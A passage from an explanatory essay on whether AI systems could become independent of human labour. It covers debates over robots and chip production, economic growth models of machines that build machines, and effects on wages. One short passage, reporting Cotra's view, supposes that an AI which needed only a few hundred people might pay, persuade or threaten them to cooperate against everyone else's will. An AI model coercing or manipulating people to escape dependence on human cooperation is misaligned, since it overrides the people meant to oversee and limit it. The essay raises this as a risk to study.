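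Lee thinks there would have to be 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots, and that reaching that number would take 10 to 20 years from a working prototype. Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). If annual output started at 50,000 and doubled each year, the total built would reach 100 million in about eleven years. If output grew fivefold each year, roughly the rate IDC reported, it would take less than six. Few industries have sustained such growth for long. Waymo had working software and plenty of customers, but its fleet grew by less than 50% in the year to November 2026.

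Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he considers it unpredictable when a design will become reliable enough to be worth mass-producing. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still haven't spread everywhere. He cannot say exactly why, since they needed no breakthrough, but he suspects a combination of repairs, human labour and thin profits.

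### What chip workers know

Robots with dexterous hands and durable joints would still have to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

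Cotra answers that AI companies have a strong reason to train models on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because chip production limits the companies' growth. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI might not need the training. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, as the original workers did.

The thought experiment is therefore harsher than Cotra's forecast, in which nobody vanishes until the AI systems have worked beside people for years. Her second answer is weaker, because a silicon wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced chip plant, and running more copies of the AI would not make it move any faster. Engineers measure the wafer along the way, but the final test comes at the end.

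The financial incentive to replace workers is also weaker than it looks. Lee doubts that replacing them would make a chip factory run much faster. If wages are 10% of the factory's costs, replacing every worker saves at most 10%, and replacing the last 1% of workers saves 0.1%. Cotra replies that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough, and that a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to build plants elsewhere. If she is right, each job that still needs a rare expert delays an entire factory, and automating it is worth far more than the expert's wages.

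There is little public evidence to settle this. Lee assumes chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to repair the machines. If so, the remaining work is the hardest kind for robots. Cotra said somebody should find out how automated TSMC's plants are and map what people and robots do at every other stage of AI production.

### A person for the last 1%

Many factories already manage well with a robot bolted to the floor and a person who brings it parts. Lee expects this arrangement to spread because a specialised machine that does 95% to 99% of a job is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid that does all of it, and a person can do the rest. On this view, robots could become very common without bringing AI much closer to self-sufficiency.

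Under the closure formula, if machines do 99% of the work, each hour of human labour supports 100 hours' worth of production, compared with 20 hours' worth when machines do 95%. Output could therefore rise fivefold with the same number of workers. But if people stopped working, production would stop at either level of automation once stocks ran out.

The tasks that still need people are also in different places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole in another country. Adding up the hours of human work therefore understates how many people the system needs.

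Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining jobs, and she compares them with language models. Programmers wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but training one model on a very wide range of text produced coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She thinks robots may learn mining, construction and maintenance in the same way. The comparison is suggestive, but most of the text was already on the internet, whereas somebody has to collect most of the data on how to repair a pump.

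### Routes that bypass robots

Self-sufficiency might not require humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that very intelligent AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines. In her original post, she imagines bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria already have the kind of closure that the lunar factory lacked, because they make all their own parts from simple chemicals and don't need a chip plant.

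Lee does not rule this out. But he points out that although aeroplanes fly faster than birds, engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. A finger that heals may similarly depend on a kind of technology that nobody has. He thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually, though it might take decades.

This part of the disagreement is the hardest to test in advance. People can count robots and time their repairs, but they have no comparable trend to measure for a technology that does not exist yet. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is evidence that research can move very fast when computers can check the answers, but biology experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

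### How many people AI needs

Because full self-sufficiency would come late, Cotra also proposes a weaker measure, the number of people needed to sustain the AI population. She guesses that it is in the tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. The guess includes miners and power workers as well as people in data centres and chip plants, but she made it without the map of the industry that she asked for.

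The measure can show progress that the all-or-nothing milestone does not. Cotra describes an intermediate stage in which an AI system has all the expertise and tells unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces, what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He doubts that even several thousand people would be enough. His first guess for this stage was also tens of millions, and he later said he did not know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

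Anyone who tracks how many people AI systems need will have to hold the number of running copies fixed. If the number of copies grew tenfold while each needed a fifth as much human work, the number of people needed would double, and AI would look more dependent on people even though each copy depended on them less.

Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI system needs the cooperation of a million people or a thousand. A system that needed a million would have trouble getting their cooperation against the will of everyone else. One that needed only a few hundred might find enough people whom it could pay, persuade or threaten.

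## Economic growth when machines can make more machines

Dependence on people limits economic growth as well as survival. Premise 4, that the number of AI systems can grow with their own output, depends on how much human work machines can take over and at what price.

### Why more tractors are not enough

On a farm that is short of drivers, each extra tractor adds less than the one before. Economists often describe this with the equation

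$$Y = K^{a}L^{1-a}$$

where Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital (tractors, barns and other equipment) and L is the number of workers. The exponent a sets how strongly output responds to capital. At a = 0.35, doubling the capital raises output by only 27%, and a hundred times as much capital raises it fivefold.

Equipment also wears out. Suppose the farm spends a quarter of its output on new equipment each year and loses 8% of its stock to wear. Wear rises in proportion to the stock, but output rises more slowly, so eventually the whole quarter goes to replacing worn equipment. If one unit of capital and one worker together produce one unit of output a year, this happens at about 5.8 units of capital per worker. The farm then stops growing, even though it still spends a quarter of its output on equipment.

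Rich economies have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution because new technology made each worker about 2% more productive a year, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). The paper, which the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026, reviews economic models of what happens when machines can produce goods without workers.

### Replacing the driver

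Let R be the number of robot workers, each able to do everything a human worker does. A "robot" here could also be a running copy of an AI model, if the job needs no body. The equation looks almost the same:

$$Y = K^{a}R^{1-a}$$

But the farmer can buy robots, so both inputs are now accumulable. Let a unit of ordinary capital cost 1 and a robot worker cost p. The farm's total wealth is then W = K + pR. Output is highest when the farmer puts a share a of this wealth into ordinary capital and the rest into robots, so that K = aW and R = (1 − a)W/p. Putting these into the equation gives

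$$Y = a^{a}(1-a)^{1-a}\,p^{-(1-a)}\,W$$

Output equals W multiplied by a constant, so it is proportional to wealth. Doubling wealth doubles output, which pays for twice as much new equipment, and the farm never reaches the point where replacing worn equipment uses up all its savings. Trammell and Korinek derive the same result for an economy where people and robots work side by side.

With a = 0.35, saving of 25% and wear of 8%, wealth grows each year by

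$$g = 0.25 \times 0.523 \times p^{-0.65} - 0.08$$

If a robot worker costs as much as a unit of capital (p = 1), growth is about 5% a year. If it costs a tenth as much, growth is about 50%. If it costs more than about 2.1 times as much, the machines wear out faster than their output can replace them, and the economy shrinks.

Self-replication therefore makes growth compound, at a rate that depends on cost. An economy run entirely by robots could grow at 5% a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. Judged by its form of growth, it would still differ in kind from the farm with human drivers, although the growth figures alone might not reveal the difference.

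Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a similar model and estimate that an AI worker would need about $15,000 of computing if its software were as efficient as a human brain. With a saving rate of 25%, their formula gives growth of about 38% a year before subtracting depreciation. This leaves out robot bodies. If every AI worker also needed a $100,000 industrial robot, growth would be about 9%. If the brain's computing power were ten times the estimate they used, growth would be about 7.5% even without the robots.

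Trammell and Korinek conclude that if robots that can do any job are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. As ordinary capital accumulates, workers become scarcer relative to it and their wages rise. In the model, a robot becomes worth buying when capital per worker exceeds pa/(1 − a), where p is the robot's price and a is capital's share of income. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has about $424,000 of capital per worker, so with a = 0.35 such a robot would be worth building at any price below about $790,000.

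All these calculations assume that somebody keeps saving a quarter of output. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when the income from machines alone can finance the investment.

### When machines can replicate

Growth can compound even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that when this elasticity is below 1, long-run growth requires technology that makes workers more productive, while above 1 it is possible through capital alone.

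Suppose one worker can have any number of machines. In a standard equation with an elasticity of ½ and the same weight of 0.35 on capital, output can never exceed 1.54 times what the worker produces with one machine. With an elasticity of 2, each additional machine adds at least 0.12 units of output a year, even if there are already a million. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, so present machines are below the threshold.

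Machines' ability to make more machines is necessary for this kind of growth but may not be sufficient, because they must also produce enough to outpace wear. If each machine adds only 0.12 units a year and 8% of machines wear out, the economic output saved must be about two-thirds of the total just to keep the number of machines constant. In the simplest version of the model, where machines replace workers completely, Trammell and Korinek interpret this productivity as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, growth becomes faster than exponential, with the machines doubling in one year and tripling in the next.

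Compounding could also begin in only one part of the economy. If machines can make more machines without people, but consumer goods still need human workers, the stock of machines compounds. If consumption depends on machines and workers through the farm's equation, with a = 0.35, consumption grows about 35% as fast as the stock of machines. If machines and workers are harder to substitute for each other than the equation assumes, consumption growth depends on how fast workers become more productive, however many machines there are.

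Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, study what it takes for robots to make robots. In their example, making robots requires both machinery and work. Even with unlimited machinery, a year of human work can provide at most two robots for a year. If one robot can do the work of ν humans, a year of its work can provide at most 2ν robots for the following year.

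If ν is 0.4, 100 robots can make at most 80 successors, those 80 can make at most 64, and the robot population dies out without human help. If ν is 0.6 and there is enough machinery, 100 robots can make almost 120 successors, and the next generation can make almost 144. The population can sustain itself only if ν is greater than ½, so a robot in this example can reproduce even if it is worse than a person at making robots.

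The general condition is that building a robot would have to take less robot work than the robot supplies, even if ordinary machinery were free. When this holds and some households are patient enough to save, income per person in the model grows without limit, even if nobody invents anything new. When the condition fails in the example, growth stops, as it did on the farm.

The condition must hold both for the robots that assemble other robots and for the robots that make the necessary machines and parts. This requirement is closure in economic terms.

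### The Duplicator

So far this section has assumed that technology stays the same, but copies could also do research. In the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, a boy walks into the Duplicator and two identical boys walk out. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky asks how such a machine would affect the economy if each copy cost something but the number of copies was unlimited. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could pursue all the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could take up physics.

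More people would have more ideas, which would raise output, and the extra output would support more people. Karnofsky thinks a loop like this may have sped up growth for thousands of years. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people, but the Duplicator would restore it.

His example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit a year. It takes ten units of output to add one more person. Together, the 100 people have five ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. The table shows what happens with ideas alone, copying alone, or both, if the number of ideas grows in proportion to the population and each idea remains equally valuable.

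| | Output at the start | Output after 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas, no copying | 100 | 229 |
| Copying, no new ideas | 100 | 505 |
| Both | 100 | About 404,000 |

With copying alone, the economy grows 10% a year. When new ideas also contribute, growth keeps accelerating, and the economy expands by about 16% in the first year and more than sixfold in the last. Growth cannot accelerate forever, and Karnofsky expects it to run into limits of energy, materials or space.

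The thought experiment makes two assumptions that favor copying. First, it duplicates people, who can already do physical work, whereas a running copy of an AI system needs chips and, for physical work, a robot. It therefore shows what would follow if premise 3 were true, rather than what copying a file does now. Second, it assumes that ideas never become harder to find.

### Ideas that become harder to find

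There is good evidence that AI systems that can copy themselves differ in kind from tools that cannot reproduce or repair themselves. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that research effort has to increase about eightfold each time technology doubles to keep progress from slowing down. Suppose AI systems do all the research but people still have to do much of the other work. A doubling of technology then roughly doubles output, which pays for about twice as many computers to do research. Progress slows down because maintaining its pace would take about eight times as many.

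If machines do more of the ordinary production as well, each improvement in technology also leads to the accumulation of more capital. In the farm's equation, doubling the level of technology eventually multiplies capital by

$$2^{1/(1-a)}$$

At a = 0.35, this is about 2.9, well short of eight. At a = ⅔, it is exactly eight, so research can keep pace. Above that, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a similar threshold of 0.68. On these figures, growth could accelerate before AI systems take over every job, but automating research alone would probably not be enough.

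Some fields need much less extra research. In semiconductors, the estimates that Trammell and Korinek use imply that doubling chip efficiency requires only about 15% more research effort, assuming other industries did not contribute to the progress. Doubling the efficiency of AI software requires less than twice as much research effort. If AI systems did this research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could improve the software further. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, extends the condition for accelerating growth to a model where better hardware and software both increase the number of these "virtual researchers".

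Trammell and Korinek calculate that NVIDIA's chips could have run about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, roughly as many as there are human researchers, if the software had matched a human brain in ability and efficiency. Their combined capacity has doubled about every ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that this kind of growth will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

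Adding researchers may not speed up work that has to happen in sequence, as when one experiment depends on the result of another. Research may also need information that only ordinary business produces, such as which parts of a machine fail in use. In that case, progress would depend on the growth of the whole economy rather than on the number of virtual researchers.

Shared learning could supply some of that information. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which activity produces data that helps to automate more tasks. In the model, neither data nor capital can sustain runaway growth alone, because data has diminishing returns and capital wears out. Together they can, because more capital produces more data, which makes capital more useful.

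*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also finds that enough automation of production, combined with capital accumulation, leads to explosive growth. In some of these models, output reaches infinity on a particular date. No real economy could do that, which suggests that the models leave out whatever would slow growth.

### Estimates of replication time

How fast machines could multiply depends on how long they take to copy themselves. Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI, gave several estimates in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. The estimates assume AI that can do the work of skilled professionals and control robots well.

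| Example | What the estimate measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip at $30,000 | Earning its price at $100 an hour | 300 hours |
| Industrial robot at $50,000 to $100,000 | Earning its price by replacing several workers | Well under a year |
| Solar panel | Producing as much energy as it took to make | Under a year, or about eight months for some designs in very sunny places |
| Duckweed | Doubling its population | A couple of days |
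| Cyanobacteria | Doubling their population | 12 hours |

A chip running around the clock would earn back its price in less than two weeks. The whole data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic cost about $50,000 for each such chip's worth of computing power, and earning that back would take 500 hours, or about three weeks.

Shulman accepts that rapid expansion would make chips more expensive, since their makers would have to recover the cost of new factories sooner. TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and $100 billion of buildings and equipment. If it had to pay for all those buildings and equipment out of one year's sales, on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. Even if the full price of a chip rose by that factor, the chip would earn back its price in only about a month.

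But a system that earns the price of a chip still needs an existing factory to make it, and a wafer takes about three months to pass through that factory. The $100 an hour is also today's price for skilled work. If a billion copies offered to do the same work, that price would probably fall, and each chip would take longer to pay for itself.

The solar estimate comes closer to a replication time because a panel's output and the input needed to make it are both measured in energy. Still, a panel does not make silicon, and the estimate spreads the energy used to build the factory over many years of panel production. An economy doubling its panels every year would have to supply that energy in advance. Shulman expects much better technology to reduce the doubling time to about a month. He points out that the price of solar panels has already fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to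 about $1.

Physical systems can copy all their parts, including those that gather energy, within days, as bacteria and duckweed do. This does not establish that industry could copy itself as quickly using steel and silicon, since it has to transport ore and construct buildings.

The interview's estimate is that the economy could double every couple of months. In the farm's model, with a quarter of output saved, growth that fast requires a robot worker to cost about a two-hundredth of a unit of capital. A doubling time of a year or so requires much smaller improvements. The estimates therefore support growth far above today's rates if robots can do all the work, but they are weak evidence for a doubling time of months.

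### Tasks that stay scarce

Growth stops compounding if it needs something that machines can neither supply nor replace. If machines can supply it, but only slowly or at a high price, growth still compounds, but at a lower rate. Some objections to rapid growth imply the first outcome, and others imply the second.

A common argument that growth would still have a limit is that some tasks will always need people. Suppose making a chair takes ten steps, one after another, and each step takes ten people an hour, so a chair takes ten hours. If machines can do nine of the steps almost instantly, a chair takes one hour. If the same workers all move to the remaining step, ten times as many people can work on each chair, and the step takes six minutes. Each chair is then made a hundred times as fast as before, but even infinitely fast machines cannot reduce the six minutes.

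Erdil and Besiroglu express the maximum increase in output as

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

where f is the share of tasks that still need people, and ρ is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. The more negative it is, the worse the bottleneck. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output can rise a hundredfold. With f = 0.25 and ρ = −2, it can rise only eightfold.

An eightfold increase over twenty years means growth of 11% a year. A hundredfold increase over the same period means 26% a year, close to the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. In both cases growth stops when output reaches the maximum. This objection therefore implies that growth cannot keep compounding if machines can never do the remaining tasks, although output might become enormous first.

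The limit on growth disappears if machines eventually learn the remaining tasks. It may disappear suddenly, because removing the last bottleneck raises output more than removing earlier ones. Automating 1% of today's tasks each year could therefore have modest effects for decades and very large ones at the end.

People may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, as they have in the past. Trammell and Korinek answer that humans have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and that machines with all of them could do the new tasks too. That seems right for tasks where only the result matters. It is less clear for a religious service or a football match, where people may care who performs it.

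Shulman expects preferences for human workers to matter less than most people think. He argues that parents would choose an excellent robot nanny that is always available over an ordinary human one. Even if he is wrong, a shortage of human nannies would limit the growth of childcare but would not stop robots from building power stations or more robots.

### Land, energy and construction

Machines cannot make more land. Suppose land accounts for 5% of production and machines for 95%, and each can partly substitute for the other. In the example with cheap robots, growth starts at 50% a year. It falls to 44% when wealth has grown tenfold and to 33% when it has grown a thousandfold. Without new technology, growth would eventually fall to zero.

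A fixed supply of land prevents endless compounding through replication alone, but improving technology can keep growth going. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, if technology improves output by 1% a year, an economy with a land share of 5% can sustain growth of 20% a year. Before automation, when both people and land limit growth, the same improvement sustains only about 1.5%.

The physical limits to growth are also far away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth could supply about a thousand times as much energy as people use now. People have built on about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the economy could grow a hundredfold before reaching such limits, it could grow by 30% a year for nearly 18 years, or double every two months for just over a year. Waste heat could also become a problem, because a large enough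 machine economy would warm the planet directly.

Construction is a more immediate obstacle. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as in those best years. Shulman replies that a larger population of robots could build more, and that governments would relax building restrictions if the rewards were large enough. The first point is sound if robots can do the building, but the second is a guess about politics.

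### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Their argument does not depend on there being a task that machines can never do. A hospital may take years to change its procedures even if an AI system could do much of the work tomorrow. A power station may need permits, a grid connection and the consent of its neighbours.

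Whether this stops compounding depends on the form of the limit. In the example with cheap robots, investment made in one year increases output in the next, and wealth grows by 50% a year. If every investment had to wait two extra years for approval, growth would fall to about 28% a year, and with five extra years it would fall to about 18%. Growth would still compound because officials would approve more projects as the economy grew.

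A fixed quota on new power stations could turn compounding growth into steady addition, even if robots could do every job. If officials approved 100 new stations a year, however many companies applied, the electricity supply would grow by the same amount each year. Once the machines needed all of that electricity, their number could grow no faster than the supply, unless they used electricity more efficiently.

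Governments would have to maintain the quota while others gained from breaking it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. People smuggled out both, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as evidence that regulation can more easily delay a valuable technology than stop it. But chip factories and large data centres are much harder to smuggle than spinning machines, so controls on AI may last longer.

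Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation, scarce resources and slow automation are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They think the same of the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, which could force companies to keep people in charge of important decisions. But several unlikely obstacles can add up to a substantial chance that at least one prevents explosive growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

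### What present growth can tell

Trammell and Korinek find no sign of the rise in growth that one might already expect to see if machines were about to start multiplying on their own. Production still requires both capital and labour, and the supply chains for robots and computers show little evidence of the growth that self-replicating machines would produce.

Shulman argues that we should expect this while computers can do only some tasks. In the past, he says, doubling computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. If AI systems were becoming able to replace people generally, that fraction should rise towards one. The fraction is a more useful sign than total growth because it would change while AI was still a small part of the economy.

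Modest near-term forecasts do not settle whether machines will ever sustain growth by themselves. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. Such a small effect would be consistent with AI remaining an ordinary tool, and also with a robot workforce that is still too expensive to reproduce.

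## Wages when workers can be manufactured

An economy of machines that build more machines could grow very fast without raising most people's pay. In the farm's equation, pay depends on how much equipment there is for each worker. Doubling the equipment raises each worker's pay by 27%, while doubling the number of workers lowers it by 22%. An economist predicting how AI will affect wages therefore has to decide whether another running copy is more like extra equipment or an extra worker.

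### Labour, capital or both

Byrnes argued in August 2025 that the words "labour" and "capital" obscure the possibility that a copy of an AI is more like a driver than a machine. He thinks economists call AI capital because it is not a person, and then expect it to behave like an injection-moulding machine. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a combination of chips, software, electricity and robots that could found and run a company or learn new skills by itself. He said no such system existed yet.

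Byrnes's main example is the price of AGI. His earlier post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, starts from two principles that economists accept. When the number of workers grows, wages may dip, but people find new things for the extra workers to do and wages recover. When demand for a product grows, its price may rise at first, but it falls later as manufacturers learn to make the product more cheaply. AGI would be both a worker and a product. If an AI worker earns $20 an hour and costs $10 an hour to build and run, companies build more of them. This brings the cost down to $5, while new uses bring the earnings back to $20, so building more becomes even more profitable. Byrnes concludes that this market has no equilibrium and that production explodes.

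In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader replied that supply and demand can balance at every moment even if the price keeps changing, and that economists routinely study such growth. The reader is correct. In the model where the farm buys robots, everything has a price and growth still compounds. Standard equations can therefore describe the kind of market Byrnes has in mind, which never settles down. The same reader expected shortages of chips and electricity to push costs up. Byrnes answered that producers would design around any scarce component, and pointed to brains as evidence that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a thinking machine. The present shortage of memory chips suggests that such redesigns are slow, at least while people do them.

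Another commenter, jmh, thought economists already had a suitable term, "human capital", meaning the skills people acquire through education and practice. The term fits the training of a model but not the copying, because a hospital that trains a surgeon cannot copy her skill into other people.

Two economists in the discussion agreed with Byrnes, and one of them called the profession "brainwashed" into seeing capital only as something that makes workers more productive. Another reader thought most economists doubt that AI will become that capable in the next decade or so. Byrnes said he didn't object to people who had considered AGI and rejected it, only to those who had never thought of it.

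Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman avoid having to choose between the two words. Their paper *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, from October 2026, gives artificial labour a symbol of its own, Λ. Without a further term for AI that helps people do their own jobs, their equations are

$$Y = K^{a}M^{1-a} \qquad M = \left[(1-\beta)L^{\rho} + \beta\Lambda^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

K and L are capital and human labour, as before, and β is the share of tasks that machines do. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how easily artificial labour, Λ, can replace human labour. Λ stands next to L because AI does the same work as people, but its owners can increase it by investing, as they can with K.

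In this model, adding artificial labour raises workers' total income if the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is below 1/a, and lowers it if the elasticity is higher. With a = 0.35, the threshold is about 2.9. Another copy can therefore raise pay as a useful tool does, or lower it as a competing worker does, depending on how easily it can replace a person.

### When machines can pay for more machines

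Edhan and Hellman mainly ask who pays for automation. Workers save part of their wages, and companies may borrow those savings to buy machines that replace workers. If wages fall too early, there may not be enough savings to fund further automation. The economy reaches "breakaway" when the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough from their own income to maintain all the machines and pay for more automation.

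Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year. Owners of ordinary capital receive $35 billion, owners of AI $25 billion and workers $40 billion. If the owners save 40% of their income, they save $24 billion. Maintaining the machines and automating the next few tasks costs $27 billion, so the owners need $3 billion of workers' savings. Years later, AI does more of the work but does some of it badly, and output has fallen to $98 billion. Owners of AI now receive $36 billion and owners of capital $34 billion. They save $28 billion, which is enough without workers' savings. The economy has reached breakaway even though it produces less, because more of the income goes to people who own machines.

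Breakaway is different from closure, which is the ability of machines to make all their own parts. An economy can reach breakaway while people still do many of the tasks, and owners of robots that could build complete copies of themselves might still need workers' savings if the owners spent most of their income on other things. Breakaway may also be temporary, because in the simplest version of the model, automating another 0.1% of all tasks costs ten times as much when machines already do 99% of them as when they do 90%.

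In the model, workers' total income falls near full automation because fewer jobs need a person, so average pay in the remaining jobs may hold steady or even rise. A job still needs a person if it includes even one essential task that machines cannot do. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, a job made up of three essential tasks drawn at random has a 27% chance of still needing a person. If they can do 99%, the chance is 3%.

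### Why tractors helped drivers and not horses

The tractor replaced the muscles of both people and horses, but it raised many people's pay and put almost all horses out of work. Suppose ploughing an acre is worth $3, and a farmhand ploughs 2 acres a day with a team of horses or 8 with a tractor. The horses cost $2 a day to keep, which leaves the farmer up to $4 to pay the farmhand. The tractor costs $10 a day but leaves up to $14.

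As tractors spread, the price of ploughing falls to $2 an acre. A tractor driver is then worth $6 a day, still more than the $4 he could earn with horses at the start. The horses plough only $4 worth of land a day, so using them would lose money even if they ate nothing, because their driver could earn $6 on a tractor.

Each tractor driver did the work of four farmhands, so not every farmhand gained. But those who left could learn other work, often with machines that also needed human operators. Horses could not learn to operate the machines, and their owners had reason to keep them only while their work was worth more than their upkeep.

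For a long time, horses benefited from technology too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* says that canals and other inventions made horses many times more productive, and that people found new tasks for them when railways took over some of the old ones. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). A tractor sales booklet of 1915 still told farmers that they would always have to keep some horses. But engines could do nearly everything a horse did, and small improvements let them do more. Rubber tyres made tractors more useful for hauling, the same essay notes. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

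People did better than horses because tractors needed drivers and other industries needed workers. A capable enough AI could fill both kinds of job.

### What it costs to replace a worker

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that if companies can manufacture workers, they may keep making them until wages fall to the cost of running one more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, restates the argument. Suppose a copy earns its owner $30 an hour and costs $2 an hour, including its share of the chips. Other companies start their own copies and charge less, until the price is close to $2. A person who does the same work then also earns about $2, which may not be enough to live on. Human populations can also grow until wages are barely enough to live on, but that takes generations, while the number of copies can rise as fast as companies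 can build hardware.

New kinds of work could keep the price above $2 for a long time. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect wages to approach the cost of a copy only as natural resources run short.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder result. An employer who uses computing power for bookkeeping cannot use it for anything else, so the real cost of replacing a bookkeeper is whatever that computing power could have produced elsewhere. In the long run, the wage for work that both people and AI do is

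$$W = A \times c$$

where c is the number of units of computing power needed to replace the worker, and A is the value of what one unit produces. The result assumes that AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing.

As an example, take an economy with equal numbers of bookkeepers and plumbers, where everything it produces needs both. For each pair of workers, hourly output in dollars is 40 times the square root of B × P, where B and P are the hours of bookkeeping and plumbing. Before AI, each worker earns $20 an hour. Then AI becomes able to do both jobs. One unit of computing power replaces a bookkeeper, and four units replace a plumber. (Restrepo counts the energy and machinery for physical work as computing power.)

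| Units of computing power per pair of workers | Hourly value of one unit | Bookkeeper's wage | Plumber's wage | Output per pair | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $40 | 100% |
| 1 | $14 | $14 | $28 | $57 | 75% |
| 3 | $10 | $10 | $40 | $80 | 63% |
| 15 | $10 | $10 | $40 | $200 | 25% |
| 95 | $10 | $10 | $40 | $1,000 | 5% |

Once computing power rents for $10 an hour, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $10 an hour or a plumber more than $40. If one of OpenAI's mathematical agents, which costs about $7.40 an hour, could do everything a mathematician does in the same time, nobody would pay a mathematician more than that for the same work.

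Restrepo allows for some work that only people do. An economy can grow without more live performances or handmade furniture, so it may never be worth using scarce computing power to provide them. But wages for this work have the same ceiling, because employers would automate it if it paid more than the cost of the computing power needed. If patients prefer a human therapist, Restrepo treats this as a job with a large c, since an AI therapist would need extra computing power to make up for not being human.

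The last column of the table shows why economists expect workers' share of income to fall towards zero even if wages do not. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Philip Trammell finds this result in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation. He compares workers with Italians, who together earn less than the rest of the world simply because there are fewer of them.

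### Whether comparative advantage protects jobs

A common reply is that people will keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because computing power has better uses than doing those jobs. This argument relies on the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time from her cases.

The reply is correct while computing power is scarce. In the first three rows of the table, all the computing power goes into bookkeeping, where each unit adds the most. Plumbing becomes the scarce skill, and plumbers' pay doubles. But with three units per pair, the economy has four times as much bookkeeping as plumbing, and another unit would be as useful in plumbing as in bookkeeping. From then on, computing power goes into both jobs. Plumbers can still find work, but their wage stays at $40 whether output is $80 or $1,000.

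Restrepo compares this to trade between a small country and a very large one. The large country can make both goods instead of specialising in one, and it can set the prices at which the small country has to sell.

Comparative advantage can also fail to keep a person in a task when handing the work over takes too long. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that let AI carry out several steps in a row. Suppose writing a report takes five steps, and a person has a comparative advantage over an AI system in the third. If handing the work to the person and back takes twenty minutes, the firm may do better to let the AI system do all five.

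Average pay need not fall, and in the example it rises from $20 to $25, although bookkeepers lose half their income. Restrepo proves that total wages cannot end up below their old level if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If wages did fall below it, a group of workers could leave, produce things as they did before AI, and earn more. Better software does not change this. If it halved the computing power that both jobs need, each unit of computing power would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same.

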